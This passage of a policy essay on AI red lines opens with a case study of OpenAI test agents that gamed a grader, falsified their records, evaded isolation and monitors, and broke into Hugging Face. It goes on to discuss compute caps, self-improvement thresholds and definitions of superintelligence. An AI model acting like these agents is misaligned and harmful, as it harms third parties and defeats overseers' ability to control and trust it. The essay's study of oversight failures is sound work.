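The model also assumes that a catastrophe begins with a trigger. In accumulative risk, the triggering event comes only at the end, and in gradual disempowerment there may be no AI failure. The mass-action line could reduce some damage, for instance by forbidding mass manipulation, but the aim of reacting fast does not apply when nothing has malfunctioned.

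### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. The case is a good test of the model because both OpenAI and outside investigators have described it in detail. OpenAI published its account as *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

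OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products carry to see the models' full ability. It gave the agents no direct internet access and meant to keep them apart, but it let them install software from a shared internal store. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

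Some agents found that they could leave messages for one another in the software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they began looking for ways to fool the grader.

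Some of the agents thought that Hugging Face might hold useful information about the grader. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next day hundreds had joined an attack on the company's servers, which involved about 700 agents in all. They did not need the attack to pass, because OpenAI's version of the grader never checked the method and would have accepted the flags they already had.

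Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

### The trigger was a badly set test

Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with a very large reasoning budget were especially likely to find the board. They rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier methods.

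Filtering this trigger would have meant removing the broken tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task couldn't be done. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. But none of the four lines would have required this. The mass-action line, which Zeng and colleagues derive from the aim of filtering triggers, targets people who use AI to do harm, but in this incident there was "no human in the loop", as Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, put it in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

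A red line that covered this phase would have to bind the developer. It might forbid running agents with reduced safeguards unless someone monitors them throughout. The rule would apply to every task because developers can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible, though they know whether their monitors are on.

### The failure, and the chances to catch it

The oversight line applied as soon as the agents got around their isolation. Many of them then tried to deceive the grader by tampering with the records of their own work. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents succeeded in falsifying part of the record. All the cases the investigators found were small trials.

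Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An automated search of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

Zeng and colleagues describe the failure of a single AI system, but in this attack the failure spread from agent to agent. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because it thought the attack was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. A human overseer could have judged each agent safe on its own and still missed what they would do together.

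OpenAI had several chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents used the software store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the message board, and resumed testing. The people leading that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

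OpenAI missed the best chance to intervene when it ran these evaluations without the monitors it already had, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It later tried its current monitoring system on the records and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Staff had already seen parts of the problem and let the work continue, so detection alone would not have been enough. OpenAI therefore now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This trigger line makes stopping the default. Staff would have had time to use it in July, because the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server about 54 hours after the main message board appeared. The weakness was also foreseeable. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*,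 from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes two exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company. They showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

Hugging Face's defenders wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Two of Zeng and colleagues' aims can therefore conflict, since a filter meant to block dangerous requests hindered people reacting to a failure. Hugging Face doesn't regard this as an argument against safeguards. OpenAI approved Hugging Face as a trusted defender after the incident, and developers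 could reduce the conflict by giving such approval before an emergency.

### Whether current models already cross the oversight line

Read literally, the oversight line forbids a system that has "the capability to bypass or mislead human oversight mechanisms", and some leading models have already crossed it. The agents at OpenAI bypassed their isolation and falsified records, and some of them ran on a model already being sold to the public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described similar escapes and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

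Zeng and colleagues' heading for the line refers to "effective" human oversight. A developer could object that the agents may have had no effective oversight to bypass, since OpenAI's reasoning monitors were off. But if that defence works, almost nothing could cross the line, because any oversight that a system defeats was evidently not effective.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about evading automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about evading people. This is some reassurance about the agents' motives, but it isn't much of a defence under the oversight line, because people increasingly oversee AI through automated checks, and an agent that misleads a check also misleads the people who rely on it.

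OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. That is strong evidence that safeguards matter, but it shows how often a model misbehaves, while the red line forbids having the capability at all. A workable version would name the safeguards and require the developer to show that the model can't get past them. The same model could then be acceptable in a closely monitored product but forbidden in an unmonitored experiment.

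The investigation ran into the problem that the oversight line is meant to prevent. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have caught a lie.

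### Why the break-in did not escalate

The infrastructure line, the one meant to stop a failure from growing, only roughly fits the break-in. Zeng and colleagues say the line should prevent unauthorised access, which certainly occurred. But its wording forbids changing the operating rules of essential systems, and a platform for sharing AI models is much less essential than a power grid. The research line applies too easily. The agents ran large research projects, without human direction, on how to cheat a test. Those projects had no benefit for humanity, but cheating on a test is far less serious than developing a weapon of mass destruction.

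The damage was small by the standards of existential risk. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the political reaction was larger and included a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence.

The harm stayed limited partly because the agents had a narrow goal. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called them "hyperfocused" on the test. They used their access to a company's servers mainly to look for information about a grader. Some also showed restraint. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. A third decided not to restart or delete Hugging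 Face's machines but continued the attack.

Chance may also have helped. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face, the victim, locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. This was the first deliberate step known to have contained the attack.

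Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and by 19 July had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the test runs. The software store had given the agents a way to reach one another, the internet and other parts of OpenAI's network, so a weakness in one shared service undermined several barriers at once. OpenAI would have had to separate those functions to lengthen the causal chain, and it is now building more isolated environments.

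People who have studied the incident disagree about how close it came to something much worse. Platformer reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a judgment about how much further the agents' behaviour would have to go, which nobody can measure. She thinks one more jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a forum version of her argument, understood her to mean that agents could probably manage this within six months, not that they would take over the world by then. The commenter doubted that most routes to takeover, such as releasing a biological weapon or launching nuclear weapons, would be open to them so soon.

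Redwood Research describes a slower route, in which agents that care only about their current task still deeply compromise a company's security or leave behind a lasting foothold. Their bad habits could also spread to later models, and more capable systems might then exploit the earlier damage. If this is right, a long interval between failure and catastrophe protects people only if they use it to search for that damage. After a breach, a developer would have to check its networks and training data for anything the agents left behind before training the next model.

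## Choosing what the line is drawn on

A government that wants to stop terrorists from making a pathogen with AI can draw a red line at several points. It can punish anyone who uses a model for this purpose, or require every model to refuse such requests. It can forbid models that could help, cap the computing used to train any model, or set a limit on the estimated chance of an attack. It can also ban a whole class of systems, such as superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody could control them. These lines bind different people, and inspectors can detect some breaches much earlier than others.

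| What the line restricts | Whom it binds | When a breach first shows | How well it tracks the danger | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Users | During the use, often after the harm | Closely for misuse, not at all for a system acting alone | Run a private copy, hide the purpose |
| A behaviour | Developers, through design rules | When the system acts, in a test or in the world | Closely, but perhaps too late | Test under conditions that don't provoke the behaviour |
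| A capability | Developers | In tests during or after training | Fairly well, though it ignores access and defences | Test weakly, or add tools after the test |
| Training compute | Anyone with enough chips | Before training starts | Loosely, and less so each year | Use better methods, or more computing after training |
| Estimated risk | Developers and whoever checks their estimates | Whenever someone makes an estimate | Directly, if the estimate is right | Choose optimistic assumptions |
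| A class of system | Anyone able to build one | For certain, only once the system exists | Well for the most extreme danger, but it misses weaker systems | Stop just short, or dispute the definition |

Training compute is the only one of these that a developer can calculate exactly enough in advance to settle the matter. For a common type of large language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple approximation:

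training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. An inspector who knows the size of a data centre could use the same calculation to work out the most compute anyone could use for training there, without seeing the model.

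A high compute line also leaves most people unaffected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A line on use, by contrast, may have to cover millions of people.

### Compute as filter, capability as trigger, risk as guide

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute, capability and risk should serve different purposes. Training compute is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is itself a rough guide to how much harm the model is likely to cause. Risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is what people actually care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI.

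They therefore want to use compute as a filter. A model trained with more than a set amount of compute would receive closer scrutiny and some precautions, such as tighter security, but whether the developer may go ahead would depend mainly on the model's capabilities. If tests showed that the model could do a specified dangerous thing, the developer would have to add safety measures before continuing.

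Risk estimates would help regulators and companies set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator limits how much AI may raise the yearly chance of a major attack on a power grid. Analysts would work out who might attempt one, which skills those attackers lack and how well the utilities defend themselves. They could then estimate how good at hacking a model would have to be to push the risk over the limit. Developers would test each model for that level of skill instead of repeating the whole analysis.

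Koessler and colleagues see two main advantages in starting from risk, even though the estimates are poor. A company that looks only at capabilities may be strict about biology and lax about hacking without realising it, because it has no common unit for comparing them. A limit agreed in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide that the risk is acceptable once it has a profitable model. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, so they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

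All the thresholds in this scheme are trigger lines, so development has to stop only if no safety measure is enough.

Later writers have mostly kept compute as a filter while trusting it less. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) regards it as a useful first screen but calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". The EU also filters by compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models on other criteria. But the Commission has given low priority to specifying those criteria, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). Until it specifies them, the EU has to rely on a crude compute threshold more than Koessler and colleagues intended.

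Others reject their division of labour and draw the red line on compute itself. Miotti's *Taking control*, written for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, proposes a global ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, except in a single international laboratory. Developers training above a lower "danger threshold" would have to prove their systems safe. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a similar ban, based on the draft treaty of November 2025, with restrictions on research that would weaken the ban.

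Miotti argues that regulators can't rely on capability tests, because they would need complete lists of dangerous capabilities and scenarios and a reliable test for each, and none of these exists. Users often discover what a model can do long after its release.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks even a perfect test might come too late, because a developer that has already trained a dangerous model can't prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. The developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train the model, but anyone who obtains a copy can run it on a few. Regulators would then have to watch small clusters of chips as well as the largest data centres.

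This is a strong argument for acting before training, but it doesn't make compute a better measure of danger. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be very restrictive. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models had used more than ten times that amount by the end of 2024, and most people would consider many of them harmless. The case for such a cap depends on how likely it is that the next, larger model will be dangerous and impossible to recall. If developers could reliably contain a model that failed a test, Koessler and colleagues' scheme would give most of the protection and be much less restrictive.

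### How a compute cap wears out

A cap also becomes weaker over time. Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so they need less computing to reach the same level of capability. If the amount they need falls by a factor *a* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* allows a model that would once have taken

*C* × *a*<sup>*t*</sup>.

Estimates of *a* vary widely. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), puts it at around 10 counting all training, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a rate of 16 to 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing required for the main training run halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, which is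 a factor of about 2.7 a year.

| Yearly factor *a* | Allowed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until the cap is 100 times looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2*C* | 8*C* | 32*C* | 6.6 years |
| 2.7 | 2.7*C* | 20*C* | 140*C* | 4.6 years |
| 10 | 10*C* | 1,000*C* | 100,000*C* | 2 years |
| 50 | 50*C* | 125,000*C* | 310 million *C* | 1.2 years |

If governments had adopted Miotti's cap in October 2023, then with *a* at 10 it would have allowed, by October 2026, models that would have taken 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with 2023 methods. No known model had used even a tenth of that by the end of 2024.

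Miotti expects the cap to need updating and suggests that signatories meet at least once a year to discuss it. At Ho's central estimate, the cap would loosen tenfold between annual meetings. To keep it equally strict, governments would have to halve it about every three and a half months. Each cut would also outlaw some training that had been legal the day before, and companies would have chips and staff ready to do it.

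The EU's experience suggests that governments move much more slowly. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were about to cross it. The Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and member states had asked it to. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed threshold captures more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Better methods also let increasingly capable models stay below it. Raising the threshold would solve the first problem but let even more capable models escape it.

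A cap would probably lose its effect more slowly than these figures imply, because all the estimates come from a period when developers were rapidly scaling up, and some improvements only help in large training runs. Ho gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In one set of experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

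Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For small training runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Spread evenly over 11 years, the earlier estimate implies that efficiency multiplied by about 2.5 each year, and the smaller gain implies a factor below 1.6. If most algorithmic progress depends on scale, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also prevent much of the progress that would otherwise undermine the cap.

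I would not rely on this to keep a cap strict, though, and a drafter shouldn't either.

Ho notes that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a millionth of Miotti's cap. The experiments also left out gains from better data and from training after the main run. A lasting cap would also change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that progress on fixed compute might eventually stall, but also that researchers might develop methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has measured *a* under a cap, and an underestimate could let a dangerous system through, so it is safer to plan for a high value.

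Barnett reaches a similar conclusion and wants governments to restrict research into more efficient training if the compute cap needs to last more than a few months. If training methods kept improving, one consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and the cap would then be useless.

### What the measure leaves out

A compute line also depends on which computing counts. Developers now do a lot of training after the main run, for instance by rewarding a model for solving problems correctly. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on this later training and applied it to a smaller model.

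The Commission counts later training towards the EU threshold, as well as the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including data the developer throws away. It leaves out exploratory research and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

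If a company trains a large model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and distils it into a product with 10<sup>24</sup>, the product can fall below the EU threshold even though most of its ability comes from a training run well above that threshold. A worldwide cap would be less vulnerable because it would forbid the large model too, but developers could still distil large models that predate the cap. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume reusing a model in this way cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.

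Inference, the computing done when a model is used, is harder to deal with. A model can produce better answers by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than is economically optimal usually makes up for about 100 times less training. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training.

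A developer who kept to a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might therefore match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. Doing so may be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but an attacker or a research team might need only a few very good answers. Multiplying this saving by the yearly factor *a* would probably overstate the total, because the test scores behind recent estimates of *a* probably already reflect some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

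Governments could also try to limit inference. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and found that the technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself. Monitoring also becomes harder if the equipment that watches the chips cannot easily distinguish training from inference, a problem that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts will grow. Barnett is a little more hopeful, because dangerous amounts of inference may require large clusters that inspectors would be watching anyway.

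### Banning superintelligence or the step before it

The critics who wanted the Global Call to name superintelligence have a good argument for forbidding the system itself. Drafters can forbid only the routes to disaster that they think of. A system much better at strategy than the drafters could find a route that breaks no rules, or hide a violation from the people checking for one.

Segerie replied that the red line on self-improvement already forbids the step before superintelligence. The campaign's wording, quoted in *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, prohibits deploying systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

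A ban on deploying self-improving AI has an advantage over a ban on superintelligence, because it applies while people can still understand and stop what is happening. But it assumes that self-improvement is the only way to reach superintelligence, and human researchers might build it themselves with more chips and better methods. The word "deploying" is also a weakness, because a company could automate its research internally and argue that it hadn't deployed anything.

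A red line against self-improvement is also hard to draw, because AI already helps to build AI. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding work on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier, and sees this as a sign that AI is helping them. A rule against all such help would forbid ordinary engineering, while a rule against only fully autonomous research would still allow research in which a person approves the results without checking them.

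One critic suggested drawing the line on a capability instead, such as a score on tests of long, practical tasks like running a small business or managing a software project. Regulators could set that line well below superintelligence, and it would apply regardless of how the developer built the system. But a good general-purpose assistant would cross it, and a system that was brilliant at AI research but poor at business might not.

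A direct ban on superintelligence covers every route to it, including ones nobody has thought of. But the ban is hard to enforce in time, because a developer can't be sure before training whether a system will surpass people in nearly all domains, and by the time inspectors are sure, they may be unable to do anything about it. The ban's effect also depends heavily on how the law defines superintelligence. And a system could be catastrophic without being superintelligent, for example if it were exceptionally good at designing pathogens and mediocre at everything else.

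Barnett would also restrain weaker systems, including any that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop a system that could, or be modified to do either. This closes most of the gap, but the category is very broad. Almost any capable model could help with AI research to some degree, so the category's limits depend mostly on what counts as "substantially" helping, which again raises the problem of measuring automated research.

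The two bans therefore work better together than alone. A ban on superintelligence would make it illegal to pursue it by methods the other rules had missed, while lines on compute and automated research would give inspectors something to check before the system existed. Neither Segerie nor his critics have shown how to draw the line on automated research, and without it inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have little to check until very late.

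How urgent that line is depends on how quickly automated research would lead to superintelligence. Philip Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results might hold back even millions of AI researchers. A shortage of computing for experiments could slow them too. But automated research would weaken a compute cap long before it produced superintelligence. If it raised *a* from 10 to 100, the cap would become 100 times looser in one year instead of two, and restrictions on human researchers would do little to prevent this.

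## Wording the line so that people can tell what it forbids

A ban on automated AI research can work only if developers and inspectors agree on what it forbids. Many AI researchers doubt that anyone can write such a rule. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was divided over red lines, and even supporters expected them to be hard to put into practice.

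Of the 25 participants, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other businesses and non-profits. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. People who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to agree to an interview. One author alone sorted the answers into themes, and the AI model Claude classified the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what researchers argue than of how many accept each argument.

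### Precision and relevance

Participants expected red lines to be hard to specify, verify, enforce and time. On specification, a forecasting researcher at a non-profit said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating until it no longer needs people.

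A rule that no AI system may start an intelligence explosion targets the right danger, but no inspector could tell in advance which system would break it. Participants suggested milestones that are much easier to check, such as a model writing 10,000 lines of code without an error, completing 40-hour tasks, or training a smaller model almost unaided. But 15 participants distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good research ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. A red line on code could therefore stop a model that writes perfect code but can't choose which experiment to run, and miss one that chooses good experiments but leaves the programming to people.

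A researcher at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify. Another company researcher thought any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" later, because AI might reach it without much happening.

The best argument for a crude rule is that it is harder to argue away. A driver doing 60 in a 50 zone on an empty road may endanger nobody, but the police officer doesn't have to debate the point. If the law only required safe driving, each driver would first judge for himself whether he was driving safely. Similarly, staff at an AI company close to releasing a profitable model can always find reasons why this model, with these safeguards, is different, but a fixed numerical limit leaves them less room to argue for an exception.

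This reply works only if the number is hard to manipulate. A speed camera measures speed, which is what the law restricts. A benchmark score is just as precise, but a developer can choose the test conditions or train a model to score just below the limit. A more precise measure is worth using even if it is somewhat less relevant, provided the people bound by the rule can't easily change the measurement without changing their behaviour.

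Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, but only five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. Field and colleagues conclude that researchers were sceptical of red lines and preferred transparency, which is a little stronger than their results support. Participants usually proposed requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research and giving outsiders more access to what they used internally. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. If that happens, outsiders would know little without such reports.

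A reporting rule needs a definition too, since a company can't report its progress in automating research without knowing what counts. But a bad definition does less damage there, because an overly broad reporting rule makes companies write unnecessary reports, whereas an overly broad ban takes useful products away. Governments could therefore start with loosely worded reporting duties and use the reports to write a more exact prohibition. Reporting doesn't stop anything by itself, however, so somebody still has to decide which reported facts require a halt.

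### Three ways to restrict self-improvement

The Beijing statement, OpenAI and Anthropic have all tried to set a red line on AI self-improvement. The Beijing statement rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Almost every part of that phrase leaves a question open.

- "Able": whether a model can copy itself depends partly on its access, so the same model might cross the line on one server and not on another.
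- "Improve": there is no minimum. An agent that keeps notes on its mistakes and reads them the next day has, in a sense, improved itself. One participant in the interviews pointed out that even compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, automatically make AI software faster.
- "Approval": a manager might approve each change, or approve in January whatever the system does until December.
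- "Assistance": people have to contribute something as well as consent, but pressing the start button might be enough.

Small changes to this wording can greatly change what the line forbids. In their introduction, Field and colleagues paraphrase it as a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their paraphrase leaves out "able", so it bans the act rather than the ability, and it leaves out "assistance", so human approval alone is enough.

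OpenAI and Anthropic tried to avoid these questions by drawing trigger lines that measure speed. Both published the wording described here in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, described a "Critical" level at which a model can fully automate AI research. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, a term that OpenAI left undefined. It also reaches it if it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation was the step from its model o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at the faster pace.

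Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined a threshold using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model crossed the threshold if it could cause two years of such growth, roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35), in one year.

Suppose a developer uses AI to double its pace of work, and progress in 2024 matched the average of the previous years, so the two baselines agree. The thresholds then compare as follows.

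| Pace | Time for one generation | Growth in effective compute in a year | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former pace | 20 weeks | 35-fold | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Twice as fast | 10 weeks | About 1,200-fold | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Three times as fast | Just under 7 weeks | About 43,000-fold | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Five times as fast | 4 weeks | About 53 million-fold | Crossed | Crossed, if it lasts several months |

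Once its pace has doubled, the developer has crossed Anthropic's threshold but is far from meeting OpenAI's speed test. At that pace, it could reach OpenAI's "Critical" level only if one of its models counted as a superhuman research scientist.

A short burst gives a different result. If a developer works at *s* times its former pace for *m* months and at the former pace for the rest of the year, its progress in that year, measured in years at the former pace, is

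1 + *m*(*s* − 1)/12.

A developer that meets OpenAI's speed test by working at five times the former pace for three months will also reach Anthropic's threshold, even if it then returns to the former pace. It will make 15 months of progress in the first three months and nine in the rest of the year, which is exactly two years of progress in one. By the end of the first three months, it will have produced about three new generations of models, so OpenAI's speed test confirms a crossing rather late.

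Both companies were right to use fixed past years as the baseline. If the rule compared each year with the one before, a developer could speed up by half every year without doubling its pace in any single year. After four years it would be working about five times as fast as at the start.

Measuring the cause of the speed-up is much harder. A company may progress twice as fast because AI does its research, or because it has bought more chips and hired more people. To separate these causes, the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, and it has an interest in the answer. Anthropic's wording also refers to the world's most capable model, which may belong to a competitor that keeps its training methods secret.

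The Beijing line requires human approval and assistance when an AI system improves itself, but it doesn't limit the speed of improvement. A hobbyist's agent that retrains itself overnight without permission crosses the line, even though this makes the world no more dangerous. A large company that moves at ten times its former pace might argue that it complies, as long as its engineers approve and assist with every change. But in 17 of the interviews, participants feared that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and an engineer who approves ten times as many changes has a tenth of the time to understand each one. So neither an approval rule nor a speed limit is enough on its own.

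### What counts as superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence depends even more on its definition, because there is no agreed test for superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early summary of the bill, defined superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead described AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

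The early version is close to what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, a 2025 Senate bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that superintelligence normally means something beyond that. Someone who supported a ban on superintelligence could have read the early summary and found that it also covered AGI.

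Which 2026 models each version covers depends first on which people "human" refers to. By 2025, a researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed already put AI at the 99.99th percentile in mathematics and programming competitions. The leading models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are considerably more capable now. A reasonable reading of the two definitions gives these results.

| If "human" means | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "Exceeds" across "most domains" |
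|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Covers the leading models and probably many cheaper ones | Probably covers the leading models |
| A trained professional in each field | Probably covers the leading models | Open to dispute |
| The best person in each field | Covers them only if fields like mathematics and programming make up a "broad range" | Probably doesn't cover them yet |

The word "domains" is just as open to interpretation. Suppose a list has ten domains and a model beats people in six of them, so it exceeds human performance in most. If someone splits each of the other four into three narrower ones, the list has 18 domains and the same model wins in only a third. A law could prevent this by naming the domains and the tests, but then, as the forecasting researcher described, a company could build a system that was superhuman at everything except the items on the list.

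The early summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. This precaution is sensible because developers can make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools or more time to reason, but it makes the line much harder to locate. A change that takes OpenAI an afternoon might take a university a year, and nobody can list every modification that someone might discover after a model's release. The September press release left the clause out of its definition.

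Both summaries add a second test, for AI that could disempower humanity. This addresses the system that is brilliant at designing pathogens but mediocre at everything else. The early summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, whereas the press release mentioned only overthrowing it. The difference is large because many models can write propaganda that would help to undermine a government, but very few people would say that any of them could overthrow one. A prosecutor would still struggle to prove that a system had this ability if it had never tried.

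The Associated Press, which received the bill before its release, reported a shorter version of the definition in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It covered any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", with no mention of domains. Courts would apply the text of the law, but the public and most politicians will know summaries like this one much better. The text also has to be clear because the bill includes prison sentences, and US courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

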